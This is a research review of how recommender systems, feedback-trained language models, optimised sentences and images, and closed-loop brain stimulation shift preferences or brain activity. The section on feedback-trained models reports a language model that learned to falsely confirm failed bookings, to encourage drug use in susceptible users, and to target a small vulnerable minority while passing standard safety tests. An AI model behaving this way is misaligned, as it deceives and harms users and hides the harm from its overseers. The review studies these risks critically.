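In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed that companies estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before they release it. Their method trains a neural network on past recommendations and choices to infer users' preferences and how they change. The network then simulates the same users under a new recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, but not a theory of how preferences change.

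The harder problem is deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes by choosing two cases they are willing to trust and penalising the system for departing from them. The first is no change in tastes, and the second is the way tastes would develop under random recommendations, which they use as a substitute for having no recommender. This substitute is very rough, since few people would choose to watch random videos.

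They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. All the users started in one region, and the researchers made choices more predictable in two others, so that the system would gain by moving users there. The table shows how much users valued their choices over a simulation run, judged by three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Judged by tastes at the time | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
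|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty satisfied its users best when judged by the tastes it had given them, but what they watched had about zero value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less, so short-sightedness only reduced the problem.

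The penalty greatly improved results on these measures, but the training had rewarded all three equally, so the high scores mainly show that the training worked, not that users would be better off. Engagement was about 30 percent lower than with the system that planned ahead without a penalty, and about 8 percent lower than with the short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising.

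In practice, a company would have to rely on the neural network's estimates of its users. When the researchers trained recommenders on those estimates alone, the penalised system still scored far higher overall, at 15.5 compared with 3.4 for the unpenalised one. But the network's estimate of the unpenalised system's score was 7.2, so an auditor using the network would have ranked the two systems correctly but overestimated the worse one's score by a factor of about two.

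*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replaces the penalty with a limit. It caps both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step, measured against what would have happened under a baseline system. The cap on the total matters because a drift of 1 percent a day could stay within any reasonable limit on single steps and still add up to a large change. Someone has to choose the baseline, though, and according to the paper, the appropriate choice depends partly on culture and the person's stage of development.

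### Whose preferences should count

Choosing a baseline means choosing which version of a person should judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of making that choice and finds that each one fails in some cases. In the paper's formal model, a person's "reward function" gives their evaluation of each thing the system does, and the system's actions can change that function.

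In the main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently rates being shown this content at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100 and would want the system to keep showing it even if he lost interest.

Recommenders trained on engagement roughly score each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Under this scoring, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so converting Bob produces a net gain from the third step onward. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a system can cause a one-way change in preferences. If the average reward is higher after the change, causing it is the best policy over any sufficiently long period. The true-crime example works the same way.

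Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because his original objection no longer counts and the system is immediately rewarded for converting him. Training chat assistants on people's ratings of finished answers is similar, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. Limiting the system to planning one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

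Serving Bob's initial preferences seems safer, since the system can't change them retroactively. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses it, the system will act to keep him one, even if he begins to change his mind. Serving initial preferences may also push people away from those preferences. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him miserable. Choosing one set of "correct" preferences for him has the same problem, and someone has to decide which set is correct. Serving the preferences he would have developed without the system also fails in Derek's case, and it rules out helping anyone develop better ones.

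The remaining two options restrict influence directly. One requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. The other allows influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as without the system. In Bob's case, both options prevent the system from doing anything. They could do the same to a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is partly to change people.

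These counterexamples don't prove that no acceptable rule exists, and a rule that fails for Bob may work well for a music app. A deeper problem is that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Every number could stay the same if the system instead taught Bob to love opera, which he currently hates, yet many people would call that education. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

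### Language models trained on simulated users

Chat assistants can also learn from their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were also language models. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

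The model had already had safety training, and almost all of its behaviour was acceptable at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging violence and drug use in users who had said they were drawn to them. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through or discouraged them from taking the trip. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

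Much of this was flattery rather than steering, because the therapy conversations lasted a single turn and the simulated users already wanted what the model endorsed. The advice setting comes closer to steering. Its users were unsure whether to try smoking, for example, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share who went ahead. Those users then gave better ratings because the simulation gave them a good experience, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

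In their most worrying experiment, they divided the therapy users into a majority who rewarded sound advice and a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2 percent, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else well. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. The harm would hardly show in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

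The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful therapy advice but improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model learned to discourage people from booking instead. Reading the trained model's reasoning wouldn't have helped much, because its reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

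When Williams and colleagues tried to train on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two steps. Their evidence is therefore much stronger for a system that exploits weaknesses users already have than for one that gradually changes what users want. They expect better training methods to close that gap, which is plausible, but their experiments don't show it.

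More recent work has focused on the simulated users. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, cite a growing body of research suggesting that training language models with simulated users holds substantial promise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to write replies that a language-model judge can't distinguish from a real user's, given that user's history. They suggest using such simulators to train assistants. A more lifelike simulator would make safety tests more informative, but an assistant that learned to manipulate it would also be better prepared to manipulate people. A simulator that writes convincing replies may also fail to predict how the person would change after six months with a new assistant.

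### A language model in place of a brain

In these simulations, the system influences its users only through what it shows or tells them. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* instead describes a hypothetical future implant that reads and changes brain activity directly. Testing this on people would be unethical, so the project uses a language model in place of the person. A second module, called an "AI-Symbiont", reads and shifts the model's activations.

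The module uses a method called activation steering. A researcher gives a model two sets of prompts that bring out opposite behaviour, such as careful and careless reasoning, and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the average for the careless prompts from the average for the careful ones gives a steering vector, v. While the model works on a new task, the researcher replaces its activations h with

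h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. If the careful prompts average (3, 1) and the careless ones (1, 1), then v is (2, 0). With α at 0.5, activations of (1.5, 4) become (2.5, 4). A negative α pushes toward carelessness. Real models have thousands of numbers at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same. The vector can also serve as a sensor, because the position of the current activations along it gives an estimate of how careful the model is being. A module that measures this position and then adjusts α forms a closed loop.

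The module's pushes improved the stand-in's performance when they matched the demands of a task and worsened it when they didn't. The losses were larger than the gains. The researchers call the losses "amputation" and conclude that the risks of misaligned brain stimulation may substantially exceed the benefits of aligned stimulation.

That conclusion needs caution because almost any well-trained system would show the same asymmetry. A model that already answers 90 percent of questions correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points but lose up to 90. Training has also tuned each layer to work with the activations it normally receives, so a large push in most directions will do damage. Random pushes of the same size would be a useful comparison. If they did as much harm as the mismatched ones, the result would show the effect of disruption in general, not of an implant that serves the wrong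 goal. The asymmetry may well hold for brains too, for similar reasons, but the simulation can't show how large it would be.

Researchers can restore a stand-in to exactly the same state, change one thing and run it again, which is impossible with a person. They can also record every activation and try pushes that no ethics board would approve on people. This makes a stand-in useful for checking whether a proposed safeguard, such as a limit on α, fails in some obvious way.

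The case for treating it as a model of a person is much weaker. *Path to Intelligence* (2025) found that a linear mapping from a language model's internal states could approximate high-frequency activity in people's brains while they made decisions, though the paper doesn't claim that the model handles sensation and movement as people do. *Talking to the brain* (2025) used neural networks that process images and text to simulate brain responses to different kinds of content, as proxies for psychological experiments. Such findings make it reasonable to predict some brain activity from a model's activations, but they don't show that intervening on the model and on the brain would have similar effects. In the simulations by García Alanis and colleagues, a network trained only on undisturbed systems failed to learn how a pulse would affect them.

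Brains also adapt to stimulation over time, and no electrode can add a chosen vector to all of a brain's activity at once. The stand-in has fixed weights and no life outside the task, so it can't show how a person might get used to the stimulation, resent it or want the implant removed. To justify the comparison, someone would have to use a model's internal state to choose an input, give that input to a person, and check whether the person's brain responded as the model predicted.

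## Experiments that steer brain activity with images and sentences

Neuroscientists have run this kind of test since 2019, first on monkeys and later on people. In the fullest human example, *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model's activations to choose sentences that people then read in a brain scanner.

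### From activations to sentences

The researchers targeted activity in the language network, a set of areas in the left side of the brain that respond when people read or listen. They measured this activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences from varied sources, one every six seconds. The researchers then averaged the responses across the language areas and the five readers to get one number per sentence.

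The researchers also ran each sentence through GPT2-XL, an OpenAI language model, and recorded 1,600 activations from layer 22 of its 48 layers. They had tried every layer, and this one predicted the brain responses best. Their encoding model predicts the response to a sentence as

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

where each x is an activation and each w is a weight. With more weights than sentences, an ordinary regression could match all 1,000 responses perfectly, including the noise, and then predict new ones badly. Ridge regression reduces this risk by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. On sentences that the fitting had not used, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56, because scans are noisy and readers differ.

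The team then used the model to score about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. They kept the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). "Turin loves me not, nor will" is a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" is a suppress sentence. Three new people read all 500, mixed at random with the original 1,000.

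The drive sentences produced a response 85.7 percent above the average for the original sentences, and the suppress sentences produced one 97.5 percent below it. Zero on this scale is the activity while someone looks at a small cross, so the suppress sentences hardly activated the language network. The sentences steered the network's activity, raising or lowering it in the same readers depending on the target. Tuckute and colleagues call the method closed-loop because they checked the model's predictions on new readers. In the engineering sense, though, the reading sessions were open loop, because no reader's response changed which sentences came next.

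The model was much less accurate about single sentences. Across the original 1,000 sentences, its predictions correlated at 0.30 with the new readers' responses, so they accounted for about 9 percent of the variation. A machine using this model could raise the average response over hundreds of sentences but would often mispredict the response to any one of them.

### Why a second test found smaller effects

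Four more people read 720 of the sentences in blocks, with five sentences of the same kind in a row.

| | Random order | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|
| New readers | 3 | 4 |
| Pause between sentences | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Drive compared with original sentences | +85.7% | +12.9% |
| Suppress compared with original sentences | −97.5% | −56.6% |

The effects went in the same direction as before, but the drive effect was far smaller. This may be partly because the effects are expressed as percentages of the response to the original sentences. Blood oxygen takes several seconds to rise and fall, so responses to sentences in quick succession add up. If the original sentences produced a larger response in blocks, the same absolute gain would be a smaller percentage.

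That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger response to the original sentences would shrink both percentages by the same factor. The drive effect fell to less than a sixth of its earlier size, while the suppress effect fell only to about three-fifths. Something else probably weakened the effect of the drive sentences in particular. The language network may have been close to its maximum response, or the odd sentences may have stopped being surprising when five came in a row.

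Readers may also have stopped trying to make sense of them. In memory tests after the scans, people in the block design recognised sentences with 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 70.4 percent for people who read in random order. Guessing would give 50 percent. But the block readers also had more sentences to remember from each session. The first test also used a separate estimate for every sentence, while the second used one estimate per kind of sentence. With so few readers, some of the gap may be due to chance.

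The smaller figure is probably the better guide to ordinary reading, because people rarely pause for four seconds after every sentence.

### What the chosen sentences changed

To find out what distinguished the sentences, Tuckute and colleagues had people online rate them on ten properties, such as how grammatical they were and how easy to picture. They used GPT2-XL to calculate an eleventh property, surprisal, which measures how improbable a sentence is. More surprising sentences produced larger responses, and sentences that were easy to picture produced smaller ones. The response was strongest for moderately grammatical and plausible sentences, which resemble normal language enough to engage a reader but take effort to understand.

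The machine's target was therefore something like how hard the language areas were working. Whether a sentence concerned other people's thoughts made no difference to their response after allowing for surprisal. Two sentences that contradict each other can be equally surprising and grammatical, so a machine with this target might not distinguish between them. The researchers did not measure what the readers believed or felt, and the memory test showed only whether they recognised what they had read.

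Encoding models that used only surprisal predicted the responses substantially worse than those that used the network's activations, which suggests that the activations contained more of the relevant information. But nobody in the study read sentences chosen by surprisal alone, so it did not test whether such sentences would steer brain activity as well.

In a smaller test with two people, the researchers used the encoding model to rewrite random sentences step by step instead of searching for existing ones. The rewritten drive sentences raised the response by 57 percent, but the rewritten suppress sentences did not lower it. Many of the rewritten sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the model. A search that goes beyond a model's fitting data can turn up inputs whose effects on the brain the model predicts wrongly.

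### Images that drive neurons in monkeys

The method came from research on vision. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network to design images for V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaques. Most of the recorded sites fired faster in response to these images than to natural ones. The researchers could also raise activity at one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, though imperfectly.

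In the same month, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reported a closed loop that scored images by how strongly neurons fired in response. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the best candidates to search through the images that a generative network could make. The evolved images activated neurons in the macaques' visual cortex more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Like the algorithm that controlled simulated neurons, this one needed no model of the cells it was driving.

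Later work made the images much harder to notice. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried something like activation steering on a monkey's brain, working through its eyes. They recorded from small groups of sites, typically about ten, in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. Overnight, they fitted a neural network, f, to predict the responses of these sites to any picture. For each new picture x, they then searched for a pattern of small pixel changes, δ, that would make the predicted change in activity,

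f(x + δ) − f(x),

as large as possible in a chosen direction. The direction might be more firing at one site, for example, with little change at the others. The next day, the monkeys saw both versions of each picture.

At one site, the original pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the altered versions averaged 514. In four experiments with more complex targets, the intended change was about two-thirds of the sites' normal range of responses and roughly two and a half times the unintended change. The network predicted stronger and more precise effects than occurred in the monkeys' brains, but it ranked the targets from easy to hard fairly well.

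The altered pictures look almost the same as the originals, so a viewer would have no reason to look away. Using the method on people would be difficult because fitting the network required electrodes in the monkeys' brains, and the researchers had to compute a separate change for every picture. They suggest that augmented-reality glasses could deliver such changes, but the glasses would need to process each view before the wearer saw it.

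Gaziv and colleagues also did not test whether the monkeys perceived anything different. Many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same perception, so a machine might change the neurons' firing without changing what the animal sees. The recorded sites are a tiny sample of the region, which has about 10 million neurons.

### Stories and pictures for chosen brain areas

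Researchers have since tried to target smaller parts of the human brain. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) built encoding models for three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The models predicted activity in single voxels, the small cubes of tissue that the scanner measures.

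For each chosen voxel, the researchers found the phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them in a short label, such as "food preparation". They then used a language model to write stories in which each paragraph matched one voxel's label. Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the maximum possible was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. The targeting was only partly selective, because paragraphs on related topics often activated the same voxels.

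A person can read the label "food preparation" and know what the story is designed to emphasise, which isn't possible with a list of 1,600 weights. But a label may not match what scientists think a brain area does. The team tried to write stories that would each activate only one of three neighbouring areas known to respond to places. Location names worked for one area, and the stories for another activated all three. The third, the parahippocampal place area, responded selectively to descriptions of unappetising food.

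In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, a deep brain structure more closely tied to emotion and central to anxiety and depression. They averaged encoding models from eight people to make the predictions more likely to hold for others, and began with 65 photographs predicted to have almost no effect on the amygdala. An algorithm adjusted a numerical description of each photograph to raise or lower the predicted response, and an image generator turned the results into new pictures. The pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, while those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles.

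Six new people then viewed the generated pictures, the starting photographs, and two sets of ordinary photographs with high or low predicted responses. The generated "high" pictures clearly raised amygdala activity above the level for the starting photographs. The generated "low" pictures produced lower average activity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gaziv and colleagues had also found in early tests that reducing activity was harder than increasing it.

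The generated pictures worked no better than the ordinary photographs the researchers had selected from a set of 72,000. For this target, a company with a large image library might gain little from generating new images and would need only a way to rank the ones it already had.

Higher amygdala activity doesn't show what a person feels either. The pictures that raised it included smiling faces, so a machine designed only to raise that activity could presumably do so by pleasing or frightening someone.

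Tailoring images to each person may eventually make them work better. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that images optimised for the same person from different starting pictures resembled one another more than images optimised for different people did. They also cite their earlier finding that personalised images could produce stronger responses than general ones in some visual areas. *NeuroVolve*'s amygdala test used the averaged models, so it did not test personalisation.

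*NEvo* (2026) extends this approach to video. It represents visual attributes as "genes" and turns them into written prompts for a video generator. It then combines and mutates the prompts whose videos are predicted to evoke the strongest brain responses.

### MindPilot and the missing control

In these human experiments, the researchers chose the sentences and pictures before each session. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts during the session. A person looks at a picture while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Software converts the recording into a list of features and scores the picture by how closely these features match those of a target recording.

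In the version that searches a fixed set of pictures, each of the best pictures has its score moved a tenth of the way toward its latest match. For example, a score of 0.50 and a match of 0.80 give a new score of 0.53. Similar pictures also receive part of the credit, and pictures with higher scores are more likely to appear in the next round. Another version blends the features of two successful pictures and uses an image generator to make new ones.

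Developing such a system on people would be slow, so for much of the work the researchers replaced the brain with a neural network that predicts the EEG response to a picture. The best of nine networks had an average correlation of 0.34 with real recordings, not far below 0.39, a conservative estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise. In simulations with a stand-in network, the images the system produced scored 0.71 for similarity to the target picture, compared with 0.57 for random guidance and 0.78 for guidance by the target picture itself.

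These simulations may make the system look better than it would be with people. In a separate test, software identified pictures much more accurately from artificial EEG than from real EEG. This means it is easier to succeed with the artificial signals than with a real brain, although Li and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an advantage of those signals.

Ten people then tried the system. In the first task, they studied a target picture for a minute, then viewed other pictures and rated how closely each one resembled the target. The EEG guided the search, and the ratings served as a check. The ratings rose over ten rounds, which suggests that the EEG contained some usable information about the target.

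The researchers also reported correlations between the EEG scores and the ratings, but they excluded four of the ten participants from these analyses because of poor recordings, without a documented numerical threshold for "poor". To keep up with the session, they skipped the more demanding methods for removing eye and muscle signals, so some of the feedback may not have come from the brain. Even if all of it did, the participants already had the target picture in mind. The system was searching for a picture that matched a memory, which is different from giving someone a thought they would not otherwise have had.

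The second task concerned mood and used people's ratings as feedback instead of EEG. People rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the system used the ratings to choose the next pictures. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. This closed loop steered what people reported, but it worked much like a music service that learns from "like" buttons. The higher ratings don't establish that people's moods improved, because a person can rate a picture of a puppy as happier than a picture of a funeral without being in a better mood afterwards.

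Li and colleagues reported no control condition for either human task, and compared their system with random guidance only in the simulations. Without a similar comparison in people, it's hard to know how much of the rise in either task came from the feedback. Participants knew the purpose of the study, so some may have raised their ratings because they expected to feel better. One useful control would show each person pictures that the system had chosen using someone else's responses. If the ratings rose just as much, using each person's own responses would have made no difference.

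### From brain responses to behaviour

A company would probably care more about what people click, buy or watch again than about activity in the amygdala. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) suggests that companies could use simulated brains in marketing, optimising material for a desired neural effect before testing it on people. Its experiment used news headlines and simulated responses from TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity. The researchers inferred properties of the headlines from these responses, but this shows only what information the simulation contains.

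Predicted brain activity may also be a poor guide to what people do. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested whether predicted responses could identify the moments in videos that viewers replay most. They did not usefully improve a forecast based on a moment's position in the video and simple features of the sound and image. The test used one model, which covers the brain's surface but not the deeper areas involved in reward, so a more complete model might do better. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine able to raise a brain response can also change behaviour.

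The human experiments each tested between two and ten people. In the sentence and amygdala studies, the main statistical tests also treated the sentences or pictures as the sample, not the people. The results therefore support conclusions about similar sentences and pictures more strongly than conclusions about other people. However, both studies also found the effects in new participants whose brain data had not been used to build the models, which would be unlikely if the effects depended entirely on one person's peculiarities.

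The effects were also brief. The researchers measured the response to each sentence or picture within seconds, so they could not have detected a slow shift in preferences.

The people and monkeys in these experiments were also cooperating. Tuckute and colleagues paid their readers, asked them to read attentively and told them to expect a memory test. Gaziv and colleagues gave their monkeys water for keeping their gaze near a dot, and ended a trial if the animal looked away. The experiments are good evidence that a network's internal state can be used to steer brain activity, but control would require the effect to persist even when the subject resists it. Researchers could test this by showing the same sentences to readers who are trying to ignore them. They could also test steering of the mind more directly by choosing sentences to change a judgement that readers make afterwards.

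## Trials that steer the brain with electrical stimulation

By 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome had used electric current to change monkeys' judgements of what they saw. They trained the monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and report which of two opposite directions the dots were drifting in. Many of the dots moved at random, and the task became harder as fewer moved together. The researchers placed an electrode in the middle temporal area, a part of the visual cortex where neighbouring cells tend to respond to the same direction of motion. On some trials, they passed a tiny current through a cluster of cells that responded to one direction, such as upward.

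With the current on, the monkeys reported upward motion more often, as if the display contained a few more upward-moving dots. They could still report downward motion when it was strong. Because the trials differed only in the current, this is good evidence that stimulation can push a judgement in a direction chosen beforehand. It doesn't show whether the monkeys saw upward motion or only leaned toward that answer. The experiment was open loop, since the monkeys' answers had no effect on the current.

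### How the loop works

A closed-loop stimulator needs a marker, a measurement that stands in for a symptom or ability, and a rule for setting the current based on that marker. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version. An electrode in the subthalamic nucleus records the local voltage, and a filter keeps the part that oscillates between 3 and 47 times per second. A second filter narrows this to the patient's own peak in the beta band. Software then makes the negative values positive and smooths the result to keep a running estimate of the rhythm's strength. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the stimulator raises its voltage over a quarter of a second to a level that has already proved effective for the patient.

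Two later experiments applied the same design to mental states. Basu, Yousefi and colleagues targeted lapses of attention in people with epilepsy (*Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, 2021). Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues treated one woman's depression (*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, 2021).

| | Parkinson's disease | Cognitive control | Depression |
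|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Strength of the beta rhythm | Estimated baseline reaction time | Strength of fast (gamma) activity in the amygdala |
| Trigger | Marker rises above a threshold | Marker rises above a threshold | Marker rises above a threshold |
| Response | Voltage rises to a preset level | Brief burst as a trial begins | Six seconds at 1 milliampere, at most 300 times a day |

People set nearly everything in this table. Little and colleagues found their threshold by trial and error, and Basu and colleagues also set theirs by hand. Scangos and colleagues chose their marker by comparing brain recordings with the patient's ratings of her own symptoms. The machine's internal state determines only when the current flows. To find out whether that timing matters, researchers have to compare closed-loop stimulation with the same amount of current delivered at moments unrelated to the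 marker. A comparison with no current tests only the treatment as a whole.

### Attention and effort

Cognitive control is the ability to hold back a habitual response in favour of one that fits the current goal. Basu and colleagues showed participants three digits and had them press the key for the one that differed from the other two. On an easy trial, such as 1 0 0, the answer is 1, and the digit's position matches that of its key. On a hard trial, such as 2 2 1, the answer is still 1, but it is in third place and the distracting 2 also has a key. The 21 participants already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. They took 216 milliseconds longer on hard trials than on easy ones.

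Six of the participants received short bursts of current to the internal capsule on a random half of the trials in some blocks. This open-loop stimulation made reactions faster at three of the four sites, without increasing errors. Practice doesn't explain the gain, because people were slower in a final block without current than they had been at the start. The effect was reliable but very small, accounting for about 0.45 percent of the variation in reaction times that other factors didn't explain.

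A single slow response may be chance, so the closed-loop version relied on a model:

log(reaction time) = b + c × s + noise

Here b is the person's current baseline, s is the extra slowing that conflict causes, and c is 1 on hard trials and 0 on easy ones. The program updated its estimates of b and s after every trial and triggered stimulation when b rose above the threshold. In three further participants, at both upper sites in the capsule, this lowered b more than random stimulation had. Technology Networks' *Human Cognitive Control Enhanced With Brain Stimulation* describes the closed loop as twice as effective as random timing.

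The evidence that timing the stimulation helped is weaker than that figure suggests. The closed loop stimulated on more trials than the open loop. Basu and colleagues found that the extra bursts alone couldn't account for the larger effect, but the gain per burst was not significantly higher in the closed loop. The two versions also ran in different people. And as b fell, s rose, so the variable the loop monitored improved while another got worse.

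This loop took its input from a keyboard rather than from electrodes. The team showed separately that it could estimate b and s from about a dozen features of each person's brain recordings, but it did not report a loop that used those estimates.

Participants couldn't tell when the current was on, although some noticed that they were performing more fluently. Two who had previously struggled with self-control reported relief from their usual anxiety, while most noticed no change in mood. The stimulation also improved performance in people with no obvious impairment, and the researchers worry that others will try to enhance healthy people this way.

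### Memory

In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) trained software to recognise from brain activity when a patient was likely to forget the word they were studying. At those moments, the software triggered stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain. Recall was about 15 percent higher than for words learned without stimulation. Earlier open-loop experiments had produced inconsistent results, but they often stimulated other areas, so comparing them with this study doesn't isolate the benefit of timing.

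Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to sending the brain specific content. They recorded from two connected parts of the hippocampus, a structure that helps form memories, in epilepsy patients as they studied pictures. They trained a model to predict the firing of cells in the second part from the firing in the first, then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern. Short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37 percent, and longer-term retention by about 35 percent.

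The model's output therefore determined the form of the stimulation as well as its timing. But the pattern came from the patient's own brain, and it strengthened the memory of a picture already on the screen without making anyone remember a picture they had never seen.

### Mood and pain

The woman Scangos and colleagues treated was 36 and had been depressed since childhood. Electroconvulsive therapy and several combinations of antidepressants had failed. For ten days, the team recorded from ten temporary electrodes while she rated her symptoms. They also tried mild stimulation at different sites, and the effects varied by site. *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), published by the team's university, UCSF, lists less anxiety, more energy and a return of pleasure among them.

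Gamma activity in the amygdala separated her worse periods from her better ones with 77 percent accuracy. The best place to stimulate was the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, a region linked to the brain's reward circuitry. The team then implanted a device designed for epilepsy, with one lead in each location. It detected this gamma marker an average of 468 times a day. The team capped stimulation at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current, so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. On an average day, more than a third of the detections would have triggered no stimulation.

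Her score on a standard depression scale was 33 before treatment and 14 after 12 days. Several months later it fell below 10, which counts as remission. On a shorter scale, her score dropped from 12 to 1 by the morning after the device was switched on.

That is unusually fast for such a long illness, but the result comes from one patient, with no sham treatment for comparison. The daily ratings include only two or three from the week before treatment and about thirty from the week after. The patient couldn't feel the bursts at the strength the team used, which should have limited the effect of expectation, but her clinicians sometimes knew which settings she was receiving.

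Past trials of constant stimulation for depression are a reason for caution. The review *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies* describes a study of the subcallosal cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, in which more than 80 percent of patients responded after six months. Everyone in that study knew they were receiving current. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, by Krystal, Chang and colleagues, summarises a blinded trial of the same region with 90 patients, in which 20 percent responded to real stimulation and 17 percent to a sham. In a smaller blinded trial of the region that had worked well for the woman in San Francisco, the rates were 20 and 14 percent.

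Krystal and colleagues, who run the San Francisco programme, argue that these trials failed partly because they used one site for everyone and never switched the current off. Some newer evidence supports their point about the site. UA.News' *Sustained improvement with DBS linked to stimulation of three pathways* describes an October 2026 analysis in which lasting improvement was associated with stimulation of three bundles of fibres. The researchers did not test whether moving an electrode to reach those bundles would help.

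The *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* summarises results from four patients in San Francisco, which suggest that the first case was not a fluke. Stimulating at least one site immediately and repeatedly lifted mood, and intermittent bursts could sustain the improvement. The trial also includes the comparison that the first case lacked. According to Veeva's *Closed Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, each of 12 participants will spend six weeks with stimulation on, six with it off and six with stimulation that follows a sham marker, in random order. If stimulation that follows the sham marker works equally well, the timing doesn't matter. DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* listed the trial as still recruiting in August 2026, with its main measurements due to be completed in 2030.

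A team at Zhejiang University in China reported more dramatic results in November 2026. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), all six patients responded to a closed-loop system called DeepAxtiv within eight weeks, and five went into remission. The team had no control group and had not published a paper or disclosed which depression scale it used. One patient's symptoms changed markedly when the team switched her stimulator off and eased when it came back on. This is more informative than the overall response rate, but nobody reported that she was unaware of the switch, and open trials of constant stimulation also looked excellent until researchers compared it with sham stimulation.

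In another San Francisco trial, personalised closed-loop stimulation reduced severe nerve pain more than a sham did (Hoodline, 2026). Researchers searched for useful stimulation sites in six people and gave permanent implants to the five who responded. Neither patients nor assessors knew whether the real or sham stimulation was running. Because only responders received permanent implants, the result can't predict how often the treatment would work in other patients. It is still better evidence than the depression cases that a closed loop can change how a person feels.

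### Parkinson's disease

Movement is easier to measure than mood, and adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease is the closest to routine use. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) compared adaptive stimulation with constant stimulation that clinicians had already optimised. All four patients were men who still had troublesome symptoms with constant stimulation.

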